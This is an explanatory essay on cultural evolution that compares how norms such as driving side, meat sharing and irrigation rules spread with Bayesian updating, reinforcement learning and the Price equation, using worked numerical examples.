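# Cultural evolution of norms and institutions as learning by a population

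## Norms, institutions and the vocabulary of learning

Cultural evolution is change over time in what the members of a society learn from one another, from cooking and toolmaking to law and religion. The phrase also names the field that studies this change with methods from evolutionary biology, and norms and institutions are among its main subjects. People copy, teach, enforce and occasionally redesign them. Some groups also spread at the expense of others and bring their rules with them.

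The mathematics of how a custom spreads through a population is much like the mathematics of how an animal or a machine learns from experience. This resemblance leads some people to say that societies learn. Judging that claim requires terms from both the study of culture and the study of learning, and the word "value" has a different meaning in each.

### Two norms and an irrigation ditch

A norm is a shared rule about what people in a group should or should not do, and people usually enforce it with approval and punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) counts both the ban on theft and the rule about how close to stand to someone in conversation as norms. Some norms are also laws, but a norm can guide behaviour even if no one has written it down.

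Neither side of the road is inherently better to drive on, but a driver is safer on the side that most others use. The driver's payoff (what a person gains or loses by following a norm, given what others do) is frequency dependent, meaning that it depends on how many others have adopted the same rule. If p is the share of drivers who keep left, and each meeting of two cars scores 1 when they pass safely and 0 when they do not, then keeping left earns p on average and keeping right earns 1 − p. Left is therefore the better choice whenever p is above one half, and a country is stable when everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right. Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*, uses the same example to explain a coordination game with two equilibria, in which no driver has a reason to switch alone once one side has become the norm.

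Norms about sharing meat are more demanding, because a hunter who obeys them gives up meat. *Contact in context*, a study of human contact with wild animals in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, records exact rules among men who hunt together with nets. The owner of the hunting dog gets the neck, whoever first found the catch gets the chest, and the owner of the net in which the animal died gets the head, back and hide. *Participation of women and children in hunting activities in Sierra Leone* describes a duty to share that is partly tacit. A villager with a large enough catch shares it with relatives and close friends nearby, and one who refuses gets a reputation for "greediness".

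People in both places evade the rule. Congolese hunters often hid small animals when meat was scarce, and some villagers in Sierra Leone hid meat and sold it elsewhere to escape the demands on them. Both studies investigated routes of infection, and neither passage measures how often people cheat. Still, people have little reason to hide meat unless following the rule would leave them worse off and they expect someone to enforce it.

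A hunter often loses little by sharing a large animal, because it yields more than one household can eat and the last portions are worth much more to the neighbours. *Meat Acquisition Skill and Male Reproductive Success in Guinea Baboons* makes this point about human hunter-gatherers, and adds that men who often share gain in reputation. *Authority matters* lists the other existing explanations of food sharing: people feed their kin, expect repayment, or give way because keeping the food would bring trouble. In its own model, people can also come to prefer sharing for its own sake after long exposure to the disapproval of elders and peers, who disapprove because they hope for a share. If that is right, the frequency of disapproval matters here too, because a hunter has less to fear where few people complain.

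The norms of driving on one side of the road and sharing meat pose different problems. Drivers all want to be on the same side as everyone else, but a hunter may do best if everyone else shares and he does not. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* (Currie, Campenni and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes coordination problems, such as which side to drive on, from social dilemmas, in which cooperation benefits the group but each member has an incentive to free-ride. Meat sharing is at least partly a social dilemma.

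An institution is a connected set of norms and roles that organises one area of life, such as marriage, property or courts. The norms of marriage cover who may marry whom, at what age and whether more than once, and what spouses owe each other and their children. Currie and colleagues reserve the word "organisation" for a particular body of people, such as one university or one bank. Their best example of an institution is irrigation in Nepal, where villagers have rules about maintaining the channels and how much water each may take. When someone breaks the rules, the others put one of the offender's cows in a pen in the middle of the village. Everybody knows whose cow it is, other villagers may milk it, and the owner must pay a fine to get it back. The norm about water is therefore connected to a punishment, a public signal of the offence and a way to settle it.

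Scholars disagree over whether an institution is a rule, such as one stated in a constitution, or the stable pattern of behaviour that results when people expect one another to act in a certain way. A speed limit that every driver ignores is an institution on the first view but hardly one on the second. Currie and colleagues sensibly use both definitions. People teach rules and legislators rewrite them, but whether a rewritten rule takes hold depends on what people expect each other to do. Neither view implies that institutions are good for the people who live under them. Some have no clear function, and some serve the minority that designed them.

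### From Darwin to dual inheritance

Cultural variants are the alternatives that people can learn from others, such as keeping left or keeping right, and sharing a catch or hiding it. People acquire variants by social learning, which includes imitation, teaching and talk. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides social learning by source into vertical (from parents), oblique (from other members of the older generation) and horizontal (from peers). Human genes, by contrast, pass only from parent to child. People are selective about whom and what they copy, and researchers call these tendencies transmission biases.

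Darwin already thought that cultural variants compete. In *The Descent of Man* he endorsed the linguist Max Müller's view that words and grammatical forms struggle for life within each language, and he insisted that the survival of favoured words literally "is natural selection". He also imagined a man inventing a better snare, which the rest of the tribe copy out of self-interest. The tribe then grows and supplants its neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* explains that it would be a stretch to call Darwin the founder of the modern theory, because modern theorists set cultural inheritance beside genetic inheritance and Darwin did not know about genes. He supposed that particles he called gemmules carried all kinds of traits, including learned habits, from parent to child.

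Lewis Henry Morgan, one of the best-known social evolutionists of the nineteenth century, held that societies climb from savagery through barbarism to civilisation. In *On the Conflicts Between Biological and Social Evolution*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1975) complained that Morgan, Herbert Spencer and their contemporaries described a course of development but mostly gave no mechanism that could produce it. They took their imagery from embryology. An embryo develops towards a form its kind has taken before, so a theory modelled on it includes stages and a direction, neither of which natural selection supplies. On Campbell's account, the social sciences had all but dropped evolution by 1930. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science attributes this partly to evolution's association with eugenics.

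Campbell's replacement was the slogan "blind variation and systematic selective retention". He traced his interest in it to W. Ross Ashby's *Design for a Brain*, which he read in 1952 and which set out the formal analogy between natural selection and trial-and-error learning. The comparison between evolving and learning was therefore present from the start of Campbell's work, rather than imported later from computer science.

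The slogan's three requirements are not equally easy to meet in a society. Variation is plentiful, since people misremember, improvise and invent. Selection is straightforward for tools and weapons, because anyone can see which ones work better in physical use. It is harder to explain for moral rules and forms of organisation. For these, Campbell needed some process that sorts whole social systems, such as conquest or the imitation of prosperous groups, and he granted that such processes "can obviously go wrong". *The Evolution of Norms* turns the same contrast into the testable hypothesis that technological norms should generally change faster than ethical ones. A round wheel always works better than a hexagonal one, but people do not agree on what would count as success for an ethical system.

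Culture has nothing like the machinery that copies DNA, but Campbell thought that upbringing, conformity and indoctrination handle retention well enough. People who pass on a tradition without understanding it cannot tell its useful parts from its useless ones, so they keep both. The traditions they keep are also "wisdom about past worlds", and may do harm once the world has changed. Campbell came to a grudging respect for tradition, and warned his audience that the address was "quasi-scientific speculation".

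A selection theory can allow for societies growing more alike. Campbell counted about half a dozen independent origins of urban life with stored food and a complex division of labour, from Peru to China. He attributed these to similar pressures on separate societies rather than to a fixed sequence of stages that every society had to pass through. In other cases, the theory predicts that societies will branch, as languages do.

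Mathematical models of cultural transmission predate Campbell's address. *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* dates the first ones to 1973, and in 1981 Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published a book of such models, adapted from population genetics. One of their cases was the fall in Italian birth rates from about five children per woman to two. Natural selection cannot easily explain this fall, since the women could surely have raised more than two healthy children. Women learned the preference for small families from peers and from their mothers' generation. According to the model, this preference could not have replaced the preference for large families if women had simply adopted whichever was most common around them. They had to be willing to adopt it when only a few of the people they knew had done so.

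Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson gave the approach its name. Their paper *A Simple Dual Inheritance Model*, a reply to Campbell's address, praised him for finding a middle ground between complete genetic determinism and complete cultural determinism. *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*, a critical history of the field, recounts how they hoped to spend 1977 at Harvard with the biologist E. O. Wilson, whose theory gave genes more influence than culture. Wilson told them his lab was full, so they rented a house in Berkeley and drove across the bay to sit in on Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's seminar at Stanford. Their book, *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, followed in 1985. Their dual-inheritance theory holds that genes and culture are interacting systems of inheritance that both shape human behaviour, and that neither simply follows the other. Its models allow for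 inaccurate copying and for a person who forms one belief from the example of many people, and they do not require culture to come in gene-like particles.

### Reward now and reward later

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. At each step the learner is in some situation, or state, and takes an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state. The rule that maps states to actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time, usually counting later rewards for less than early ones.

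Suppose, to stay with meat, that an invented hunter makes a catch every day and either shares it or keeps it. For a hunter in good standing, sharing brings a reward of 2 a day, which includes gifts from the neighbours. Keeping the whole catch brings 3. But the neighbours find out, and from the next day on the hunter is in bad standing and gets 1 a day for good. The reward favours keeping. To see what the hunter should do, one needs the value function, which gives the total future reward a learner expects from a given state:

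v(s) = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … ], starting in state s and following a fixed policy

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and E is the average over chance outcomes. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, good standing is worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20 to a hunter who always shares. It is worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 to a hunter who keeps the catch today, where 3 is today's reward and 10 is the value of bad standing. The two policies tie at γ = 0.5, and below that a hunter does better, by this measure, to keep the meat.

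A real learner has to estimate these numbers from experience, which means sometimes trying an action that looks worse in case it proves better. In this example, keeping the catch even once ruins a hunter's standing for life. A hunter who sees this happen to a greedy neighbour learns the same thing without losing any standing, which is a large part of the case for social learning.

### What "value" does not mean

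In the earlier example, reward and value favor different options. One option gives the higher reward today, 3 against 2, but the other has the higher value over time, 20 against 12. Reward comes from outside the learner, while value is a forecast of reward and can be wrong.

An objective function is a quantity that a process increases, or would have to increase to count as optimising. For the hunter it is expected discounted reward from the first day on. This is also the value of the starting state, so people easily confuse the objective with the value function. The objective ranks whole policies, whereas a value function gives a number to each state under one policy. An engineer writes down a learning system's objective in advance, but nobody did so for the customs of a village, and a process can change for centuries without steadily increasing any quantity.

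Fitness is a term from evolution. Biological fitness concerns survival and offspring, while cultural fitness is the rate at which a variant gains or loses adherents relative to its rivals. The two can diverge widely, as in the Italian case, where the small family spread even though the women who adopted it left fewer children. Jansson calls cultural fitness "not well-defined" because it varies with context, has several dimensions and depends on what goes on in people's heads. He suggests that expected reward might serve as fitness in a population of reinforcement learners, but fitness would then have more to do with whether people stick with a practice than with whether they pass it on.

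Moral values, meaning what people hold to be good, fair or obligatory, are different from the values in a value function. A hunter can think it right to share and expect to lose by it, without contradiction. The value function in the example does not include fairness, though it could have if the modeller had made the hunter's sense of having acted well part of the reward.

The claim that "societies learn" raises three separate questions. The first is whether a society changes by a rule that looks like learning. A society of drivers does if they drift towards whichever side of the road has served them better. The second is whether that rule improves anything. In this example it will reduce collisions, though the drivers may settle on the left or the right only because most of them began there. The third is whether the society itself values anything, which improvement alone would not show.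 Campbell pointed out that the human eye and the octopus eye are both very well suited to seeing, although none of the cells or genes involved was ever aware of it.

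## The equations shared by selection and learning

Change in a society resembles learning if the share of people following each custom changes the way a learner's beliefs or habits do. In simple cases the equations match exactly, and the algebra can be checked by hand.

For the population the rule is the replicator equation, under which a variant's share grows in proportion to its fitness relative to the average. If norm i has share xᵢ and fitness wᵢ, its share in the next generation is

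xᵢ′ = xᵢwᵢ / w̄, with w̄ = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

where w̄ is the mean fitness of the population. For the learner it is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The learner gives each hypothesis Hᵢ a starting probability, the prior, and then sees some evidence E. The likelihood P(E | Hᵢ) is the chance of seeing that evidence if Hᵢ is true. The revised probability, or posterior, is

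P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) P(E | Hᵢ) / P(E)

where P(E) is the average of the likelihoods, weighted by the priors. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, and Harper (2010), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, noticed independently that these are one formula with two sets of labels.

| In a population | In a Bayesian learner |
|---|---|
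| Share of a norm | Prior probability of a hypothesis |
| Fitness of the norm | Likelihood of the evidence under that hypothesis |
| Mean fitness | Overall probability of the evidence |
| Share in the next generation | Posterior probability |

### A norm that grows like a belief

In a hypothetical village, 20 adults follow norm A and 80 follow norm B. Each adult tries to teach their norm to one child. A's followers succeed 75% of the time and B's followers 50%, so the norms have fitnesses of 0.75 and 0.50. Fifteen children learn A and 40 learn B, so A's share rises from 20% to 15/55, or 27.3%. The 45 children who learned neither norm then each copy a randomly chosen child who did learn one, which on average leaves the shares unchanged.

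Now you draw a coin from a bag in which 20% of the coins land heads 75% of the time and the rest are fair. You toss it once and get heads. The probability that the coin is biased is (0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.50), again 27.3%.

The odds of A to B start at 1 to 4, and each generation multiplies them by 0.75/0.50, or 1.5. A's share therefore rises to 27.3%, 36.0% and 45.8%, then passes half in the fourth generation, at 55.9%. Four heads in a row would change the odds for the coin by the same amounts. Only the ratio of the fitnesses matters, so fitnesses of 1.5 and 1.0 would have produced the same shares.

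A coin can also land tails, which would halve the odds that it is biased. Because evidence can shift in this way, Shalizi compares Bayesian updating to natural selection in a fluctuating environment, with no new variants. Under his conditions, the learner's belief concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the process that generated the data, even if all of them are wrong, and the diversity of hypotheses falls along the way. The counterpart in a village would be a norm that prevails because it did best on average among those available, though it could still be a bad norm.

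Children also misremember what adults teach them, and some people invent new norms. The biological counterpart is mutation, which has no equivalent in Bayes' rule for a fixed list of hypotheses. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, regards this as a serious limit on the analogy. Drawing on Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, he splits each generation into a selection step, which is a Bayesian update, and a mutation step, which moves some people from one variant to another. If one child in ten ends up with the other norm, A's share after the first generation is 31.8% instead of 27.3%. In the long run A levels off at about 76%, because children who switch to B replace the B holders removed by selection.

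I think the objection is weaker than Iacovacci makes it. As he notes, the two steps match a hidden Markov model, which statisticians use to track something that changes while they observe it. A Bayesian who suspected that someone secretly swapped the coin one time in ten would revise in the same way. But good tracking requires the learner to assume roughly the right rate of change, and there is no reason for a village's rate of misremembering to be close to the rate at which its circumstances change.

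### Trial and error by one person

The replicator equation also describes a single person forming a habit. *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) uses a version of Bush and Mosteller's psychological theory of learning from the 1950s. In this model, a person has a probability of choosing each option but no opinion about which is better. When an option yields a payoff, the probability of choosing it rises by an amount proportional to that payoff.

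*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the exact rule. Let p be the probability of choosing A, u the payoff, scaled between 0 and 1, and α a small step size. The person raises p by αu(1 − p) after choosing A and lowers it by αup after choosing something else.

With p = 0.2, α = 0.1 and the village's numbers as payoffs, choosing A raises p from 0.20 to 0.26, and choosing B lowers it to 0.19. The person chooses A a fifth of the time, so the average change is 0.2 × 0.06 − 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.004. In the continuous replicator equation, p changes at the rate p(u_A − ū), where ū is the average payoff. Multiplied by the step size α, this rate gives 0.1 × 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.55), which is also 0.004. The two are always equal, because both reduce to αp(1 − p)(u_A − u_B). If the steps are small and frequent enough, chance averages out and the person's choice probabilities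 follow the replicator equation over any fixed stretch of time.

The restriction to "any fixed stretch of time" is important because every payoff strengthens the choice that produced it, including the worse choice. A learner who starts with p = 0.2 and keeps α at 0.1 has about a 1.5% chance of never trying A, because each success with B makes the next B more likely. Börgers and Sarin also found that their learning model matches the replicator equation only under certain conditions. Under other conditions, the model also produces probability matching, the tendency to choose each option about as often as it pays off.

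*Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) describes several reinforcement schemes, besides the one Börgers and Sarin chose, that lead to the same equation. Exploration in learning also has a counterpart in cultural evolution. In Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, the learner estimates what each action is worth and usually explores by trying the apparently worse ones now and then. Garrido-Merchán reports that for one version of this method, the limit is the replicator equation plus a term that pulls all the options towards equal probability, much as the misremembering children pulled the village back towards B.

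Computer scientists use nearly the same rule for a decision-maker who must choose repeatedly among the same options without knowing which is best. Their multiplicative weights algorithm keeps a weight for each option. After every round, it multiplies each weight by a factor that is larger the better that option did, then rescales the weights to add up to one. This is the replicator equation if the factors are fitnesses, and Bayes' rule if they are likelihoods. Shalizi remarks that nearly all his main results would still hold if the options were scored differently, as long as each option's average score converges.

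This connection also guarantees a level of performance, which the resemblance to Bayes' rule alone does not. Regret, in this literature, is how much worse a learner did than it would have done by sticking to the single best option from the start. Suppose the norms in the village multiply freely, with no children left over to copy their peers. After T generations the population is 0.2 × 0.75ᵀ + 0.8 × 0.50ᵀ times its original size, where the two terms count the followers of each norm. This is at least a fifth of 0.75ᵀ, the growth of a village that had followed A from the beginning. Starting out ignorant therefore reduces the village's final size by at most a factor of five, however many generations pass, so the average loss per generation goes to zero as T grows.

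The same reasoning works when fitnesses vary from one generation to the next. But regret is calculated from the scores that actually occurred. If everybody else drives on the right, a driver has no regret about doing the same, even if everyone would have been safer driving on the left. A population can therefore satisfy the guarantee and still be stuck with the worse convention.

### When success depends on numbers

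The adults in the village taught equally well however many others followed their norm, but a driver's payoff is frequency dependent, because it depends on how many others keep to the same side. Suppose the fitness of each side equals its share of drivers. If 20% of drivers keep left, the share falls to 0.04/0.68, or 5.9%, in the next generation and to 0.4% in the one after that. If 80% start on the left, the left takes over just as quickly. A Bayesian who reasoned like this would treat a hypothesis as better supported because he already believed it. Harper and Shalizi both describe Bayesian updating as a special case of the replicator equation because the equation allows fitness to depend on the whole population, whereas in ordinary Bayesian inference the likelihood of the evidence does not depend on how many people already believe the hypothesis, or how strongly one believes it oneself.

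A population of this kind may also fail to settle. Harper proved that when a population is near a mixture of variants that resists invasion by nearby mixtures, it moves steadily closer to that mixture. He measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which statisticians also use to describe how far a belief is from the truth. Rock-paper-scissors has no such mixture. When Garrido-Merchán simulated a population playing it with starting shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, the shares circled the equal split without approaching it. The average payoff stayed at zero throughout, so someone who watched only the payoff would have thought the population had finished learning.

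How much of the Bayesian reading survives frequency dependence? Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, give an exact answer for games between two players. Almost any positive numbers can pass for likelihoods for a single generation. Their requirement is stricter. Each strategy must stand for one fixed hypothesis about what the other player will do, and its expected payoff must measure how well that hypothesis predicts the other player's behaviour. (In the continuous equation, payoff takes the place of the logarithm of the likelihood.)

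They prove that for a player with two strategies, this works if and only if neither strategy weakly dominates the other. A strategy weakly dominates another if it is never worse, whatever the other player does, and sometimes better. The probabilities in a hypothesis must add up to one, so a hypothesis that gives more probability than its rival to one event must give less to some other event. It therefore predicts better in some cases and worse in others, so a weakly dominant strategy cannot be a hypothesis of this kind. For players with more than two strategies, the condition is stricter and can fail even when no strategy dominates another.

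The driving game passes the test. With a payoff of 1 for passing safely and 0 otherwise, "keep left" corresponds to the hypothesis that an oncoming driver keeps left with a probability of 73%, and "keep right" to the hypothesis that the driver keeps right with the same probability. The oncoming traffic is the evidence, so the drivers are making an inference about each other. A population that has converged on the left has learned that people there drive on the left, and its own convergence is what made this true.

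Meat sharing can't be read as Bayesian updating if a hunter does better by hiding the catch whether or not the others share, because hiding is then dominant. Enforcement does not necessarily restore the Bayesian reading, because punishment harsh enough to make sharing always the better choice makes sharing dominant instead. Many of the norms that people most want to explain are responses to social dilemmas, and the match with Bayes' rule fails in the textbook form of such a dilemma.

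Changing the payoffs can preserve the match. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also study a version, due to Ay and Erb, that scores strategies with the logarithms of the other player's choice probabilities. This version counts as Bayesian updating in every game, but it reverses the outcome of every game with a strictly dominant strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of a two-person social dilemma, both players end up cooperating. In the Harmony game, where cooperating is each player's best choice whatever the other does, both end up defecting. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against treating the Bayesian version as better, and they leave open whether any practical learning method follows it. I think the Harmony game shows more broadly that a process can be Bayesian in form and still lead everyone away from an outcome they all prefer.

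### The Price equation and Frank's law

The replicator equation tracks shares. To track an average, such as how much meat people give away, biologists use the Price equation. Let θᵢ be the percentage of a catch that norm i tells a hunter to give away, so that the village average is θ̄ = Σxᵢθᵢ. Subtracting the old average from the new one and rearranging gives

Δθ̄ = Σ(Δxᵢ)θᵢ + Σxᵢ′(Δθᵢ)

The sum containing Δxᵢ is the effect of selection, in which shares change while each norm stays as it was. The sum containing Δθᵢ is the effect of transmission, in which a norm changes as it passes from one person to the next. If rᵢ = wᵢ/w̄ is relative fitness, then Δxᵢ = xᵢ(rᵢ − 1), and because relative fitness averages one, the selection sum is the covariance between fitness and generosity:

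Δθ̄ = Cov(r, θ) + E(rΔθ)

Suppose hunters give away 60% of a catch under norm A and 20% under norm B. If 20% of the village follows A, the average share given away is 28%. One generation of selection raises the proportion following A to 27.3% and the average to 30.9%, so the selection term is 2.9 percentage points. If every child also gives 5 points less than the adult who taught them, the transmission term is −5 and the average falls to 25.9%, even though norm A has spread.

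Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, takes one further step. The slope of fitness against generosity, as a statistician would fit it, equals their covariance divided by the variance in generosity. The selection term is therefore variance times slope. In the village the variance is 256 and the slope is about 0.0114 per percentage point, which multiply to the same 2.9. Frank calls the slope the force and the variance the metric, meaning the factor that converts a push into a distance. He calls the transmission term bias and adds random noise:

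change = metric × force + bias + noise

Gradient descent, the method used to train most neural networks, fits the same pattern, although the network has a single set of parameters rather than a population. The algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's performance, which is the force, and moves the parameters a short way in the direction of improvement. Frank links the two cases by letting the variants in a population converge on their average. The fitted slope then becomes a gradient, and some other measure of scale has to replace the variance.

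| Process | Metric | Force | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection among norms | Variance among people | Slope of fitness against the trait | Systematic change in transmission |
| Basic gradient descent | A fixed step size | Slope of performance | None |
| Newton's method | Inverse of the curvature of performance | Slope of performance | None |
| Adam, a common training algorithm | A scale adjusted from past steps | Slope of performance | Momentum from past steps |

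In this comparison, the variance in a society's behavior corresponds to its learning rate. If norm A were to give 30% instead of 60%, the variance in the village would drop from 256 to 16, and the same slope of fitness would move the average by less than 0.2 points per generation. In a village where everyone gives the same amount, selection cannot move the average, however large the benefit of giving more.

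The table doesn't show that the two slopes have different origins. An engineer picks a performance measure first, and the algorithm then computes its slope. Nobody in the village picked a measure, and the slope there summarizes who ended up with more pupils.

### Does the same equation mean that societies learn?

Frank describes his law as "not an empirical hypothesis but rather a universal mathematical structure" and acknowledges that, in its purely descriptive use, fitness is just the new share divided by the old one. Suppose that a flood kills villagers at random and happens to leave A with 27.3% of the survivors. The change fits both the replicator equation, with fitnesses of 0.75 and 0.50, and Bayes' rule, though nobody has learned anything. Similarly, if someone puts 200 euros into an account that earns 5% and 800 into one that earns 2%, the accounts' shares of the total follow the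 replicator equation exactly, but no learning is involved. Iacovacci points out that many systems grow in proportion and have a fixed total without inferring anything.

*Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning* (Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues, 2022) treats learning as a process that occurs in all evolving systems, living or not, including the universe itself. Its first principle is that every such system has a loss function, a quantity that the system reduces as it evolves. The paper assumes this function rather than finding it. And if even the universe learns by this definition, it is uninformative to say that a society does.

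The equation becomes testable if someone measures fitness independently of the outcome. A researcher could record how often A adults and B adults succeed in teaching and use those rates to predict a share of 27.3%, which could turn out to be wrong. Frank also allows for this. He distinguishes between using a known rule to work out a future state, as most algorithms do, and inferring a hidden rule from observed changes. He holds that natural selection implicitly infers a hidden rule, because it builds what has worked into later generations.

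I think that is fair for a bird's wing, which reflects something about air, but it is less clear for a norm. In the village, success in teaching took the place of the likelihood. If the process learned anything, it learned which norm is easier to teach, and a norm might be easy to teach because it is useful, because it rhymes, or because adults beat the children who get it wrong. We have to say what the new share is the probability of before we call it a posterior probability.

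Garrido-Merchán grades comparisons between games and learning problems as definitional identities, exact reductions that rest on a theorem, or structural analogies, in which two models share a form but the translation loses their solutions or needs assumptions that often fail. By that standard, the match between Bayes' rule and selection at fixed fitnesses is an identity, and Börgers and Sarin's result is an exact limit. The claim that societies learn is at best an analogy until someone shows what a particular society was learning about and that the fitnesses in that society tracked it.

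Selection is also limited to the variants that exist. If no one in the village follows norm C, its share is zero, and zero times any fitness is zero. Likewise, a Bayesian who gives a hypothesis a prior of exactly zero can never raise its probability by updating, and the advice never to assign such a prior is called Cromwell's rule. A person can follow this advice by reserving some probability for ideas that seem unlikely, but a village has no share reserved for a norm that nobody has thought of, so the norm can't spread until someone invents it or brings it from elsewhere.

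Iacovacci's alternative centres on this supply of new variants. He proposes treating evolution as causal inference, in which each mutation is a small natural experiment with the unmutated parent as the control. The proposal works best for organisms that reproduce asexually in a stable environment, and where one individual's traits do not affect another's fitness. It fits norms badly because people often change a rule expecting the change to help, so the "treatment" is not random, and because the new rule's success usually depends on how many others adopt it.

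Learning theory offers a more demanding criterion than a shared equation. A system must generalise, which means doing well under conditions that were not part of its training. Engineers check this by testing the trained system on data they held back. In *Evolutionary Connectionism*, Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) ask whether living things can likewise evolve ways of developing that will suit environments they have not yet met. They argue that finding only what was fit in past environments is just conventional evolution. They challenge the usual view that selection cannot prepare for anything it has not encountered.

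Watson and colleagues draw on models of neural networks in their reply. A network adjusts its connections using only past examples, but it can respond well to a new example if its connections have captured structure that the new example shares with the old ones. They argue that natural selection can do the same when it acts on the relationships between parts, such as which genes regulate which others, as well as on the parts themselves. A lineage could then come to vary in directions that have tended to be useful. This can happen without foresight as long as the future environment shares some underlying structure with the past one, even if the particular conditions are new.

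The criterion carries over quite directly to norms. Two villages, for example, might share an irrigation channel with others downstream. One village's rule gives each field two hours of water a day, and the other's gives each field an equal part of whatever is flowing. Both rules may have spread by the same equation, at the same speed, through decades of ordinary rainfall. In the first severe drought, the two-hour rule may leave the last fields dry, while the equal-part rule still determines how to divide the water. This difference comes from the content of the rules and could not have been predicted from how common each rule was over time.

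Like the equal-part rule, a good Bayesian hypothesis implies something about cases that no one has seen yet. Testing whether a society has learned in this sense would require comparing how its existing rules perform when conditions change in a new way with how the rules of a less experienced society perform. A better fit to the past would not be enough to show learning, because a village that had only memorised its past would fit it equally well.

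## How people copy norms and what a population learns from it

The replicator equation represents the fitness of a norm as a number. In a village, that fitness results from many small decisions, such as when a child believes one aunt over another or a farmer imitates the neighbour with the best harvest. What a population learns depends on what people base these decisions on. They can pool the experience of thousands by copying whatever gives good results, but if they copy whatever is common or easy to remember, a norm can spread just as far without any evidence that it works.

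### Whom and what people copy

In Boyd and Richerson's account, guided variation happens when people learn something for themselves and pass it on. Suppose a farmer grows up with the rule that each field gets two hours of water, finds that sandy soil needs three, and teaches her children to allow three. If other farmers on sandy soil make the same discovery, the local rule shifts towards three hours, even though nobody has preferred one teacher to another. Guided variation can therefore change a village where everyone starts with the same rule, whereas selective copying needs at least two variants to choose between.

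People also choose between rules by their content. A villager may compare two ways of dividing water and prefer the fairer one, or may remember one because it rhymes. In Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's model, small families spread in Italy through this kind of preference.

Learners can often see who is doing well more easily than they can see why. Someone who copies the best farmer in the village may copy her prayers and dress along with her watering rule. Copying prestigious people is less directly tied to results, because it relies on other people's judgement of who deserves respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes fieldwork in Fiji by Joseph Henrich and James Broesch, who found that people with a reputation for growing yams were also the ones others asked about fishing. Some of what learners copy from such people will be useless. Copying them still helps if respected people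 do better than average in ways that affect survival, and if learners pick up enough of what makes them do better.

Cultural evolutionists define conformity more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech. If 70% of people eat with chopsticks, a child who copies a random adult has a 70% chance of learning to use them. The child is a conformist in the narrower sense only if the chance is higher than 70%. This makes conformity hard to detect, because most children would follow the majority even if they copied adults at random. The encyclopedia notes that the philosopher Tim Lewens doubts both the theoretical and the empirical case for conformity.

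Richerson and Boyd (2005) admit in *Not By Genes Alone* that the quantitative roles of these forces "are scarcely known". They mostly had to choose examples in which one force was arguably dominant, although several usually act at once. The models below show how each force would affect the spread of a norm at a given strength, but not how strong the force is in any particular society.

### A better norm that needs a third of the village

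Suppose norm A is better than norm B for anyone who follows it, and a share p of the village follows A. Each season, every villager meets one other at random. A follower of B who meets a follower of A sees the better results and switches with probability s. A share 1 − p of the village follows B, and each of them has a chance p of meeting a follower of A, so the share following A grows by sp(1 − p) each season.

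Now add conformity. Each villager also looks at three others. If two of the three follow A, an unbiased copier adopts A with probability 2/3, and a conformist does so with probability 2/3 + D/3. If only one of the three follows A, the conformist's probability is 1/3 − D/3. Averaged over all possible trios, conformity changes A's share by Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is negative while A is in the minority and positive once it is in the majority. Adding the two effects gives

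Δp = p(1 − p)[s + D(2p − 1)]

With s = 0.1 and D = 0.3, the bracket is zero when p is one third. The better norm takes over if its share starts above that level and dies out if it starts below.

| Share following A | Change per season without conformity (D = 0) | Change per season with D = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +1.6 points | −1.3 points |
| 33.3% | +2.2 points | 0 |
| 40% | +2.4 points | +1.0 point |
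| 60% | +2.4 points | +3.8 points |
| 80% | +1.6 points | +4.5 points |

In general the threshold is (1 − s/D)/2, and it exists only when D is larger than s. Norm A is better however many people follow it, so the threshold comes entirely from how people copy. Conventions such as driving on the left also have tipping points, but their payoff depends on how many people follow them. A single reformer would fail in this village, and so would a group making up 30% of it, even though their rule is better for everyone who tries it.

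One reason conformity may have evolved is that it protects a common norm from copying mistakes. Suppose 90% of adults follow A, and one child in ten ends up with the wrong norm. These mistakes move 9% of the village from A to B and 1% from B to A, leaving A at 82%. If the children then adjust to one another with D = 0.3, A recovers to 84.8%. With D = 1, the strongest conformity this rule allows, it reaches 91.4%, slightly more than it had before. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a model by Henrich and Boyd that shows more generally that a population can inherit its customs quite reliably even if each person copies badly. However, conformity strong enough to protect a good norm from error also keeps a better norm from spreading.

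The way innovations spread gives some support to biased copying. One of the most robust findings in a literature of more than 3,000 studies is that adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again (Henrich 2001). The models of biased copying in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations* consistently produce this curve, especially with some conformity. When Henrich combines copying with individual learning from the environment, the curve is S-shaped only if copying predominates.

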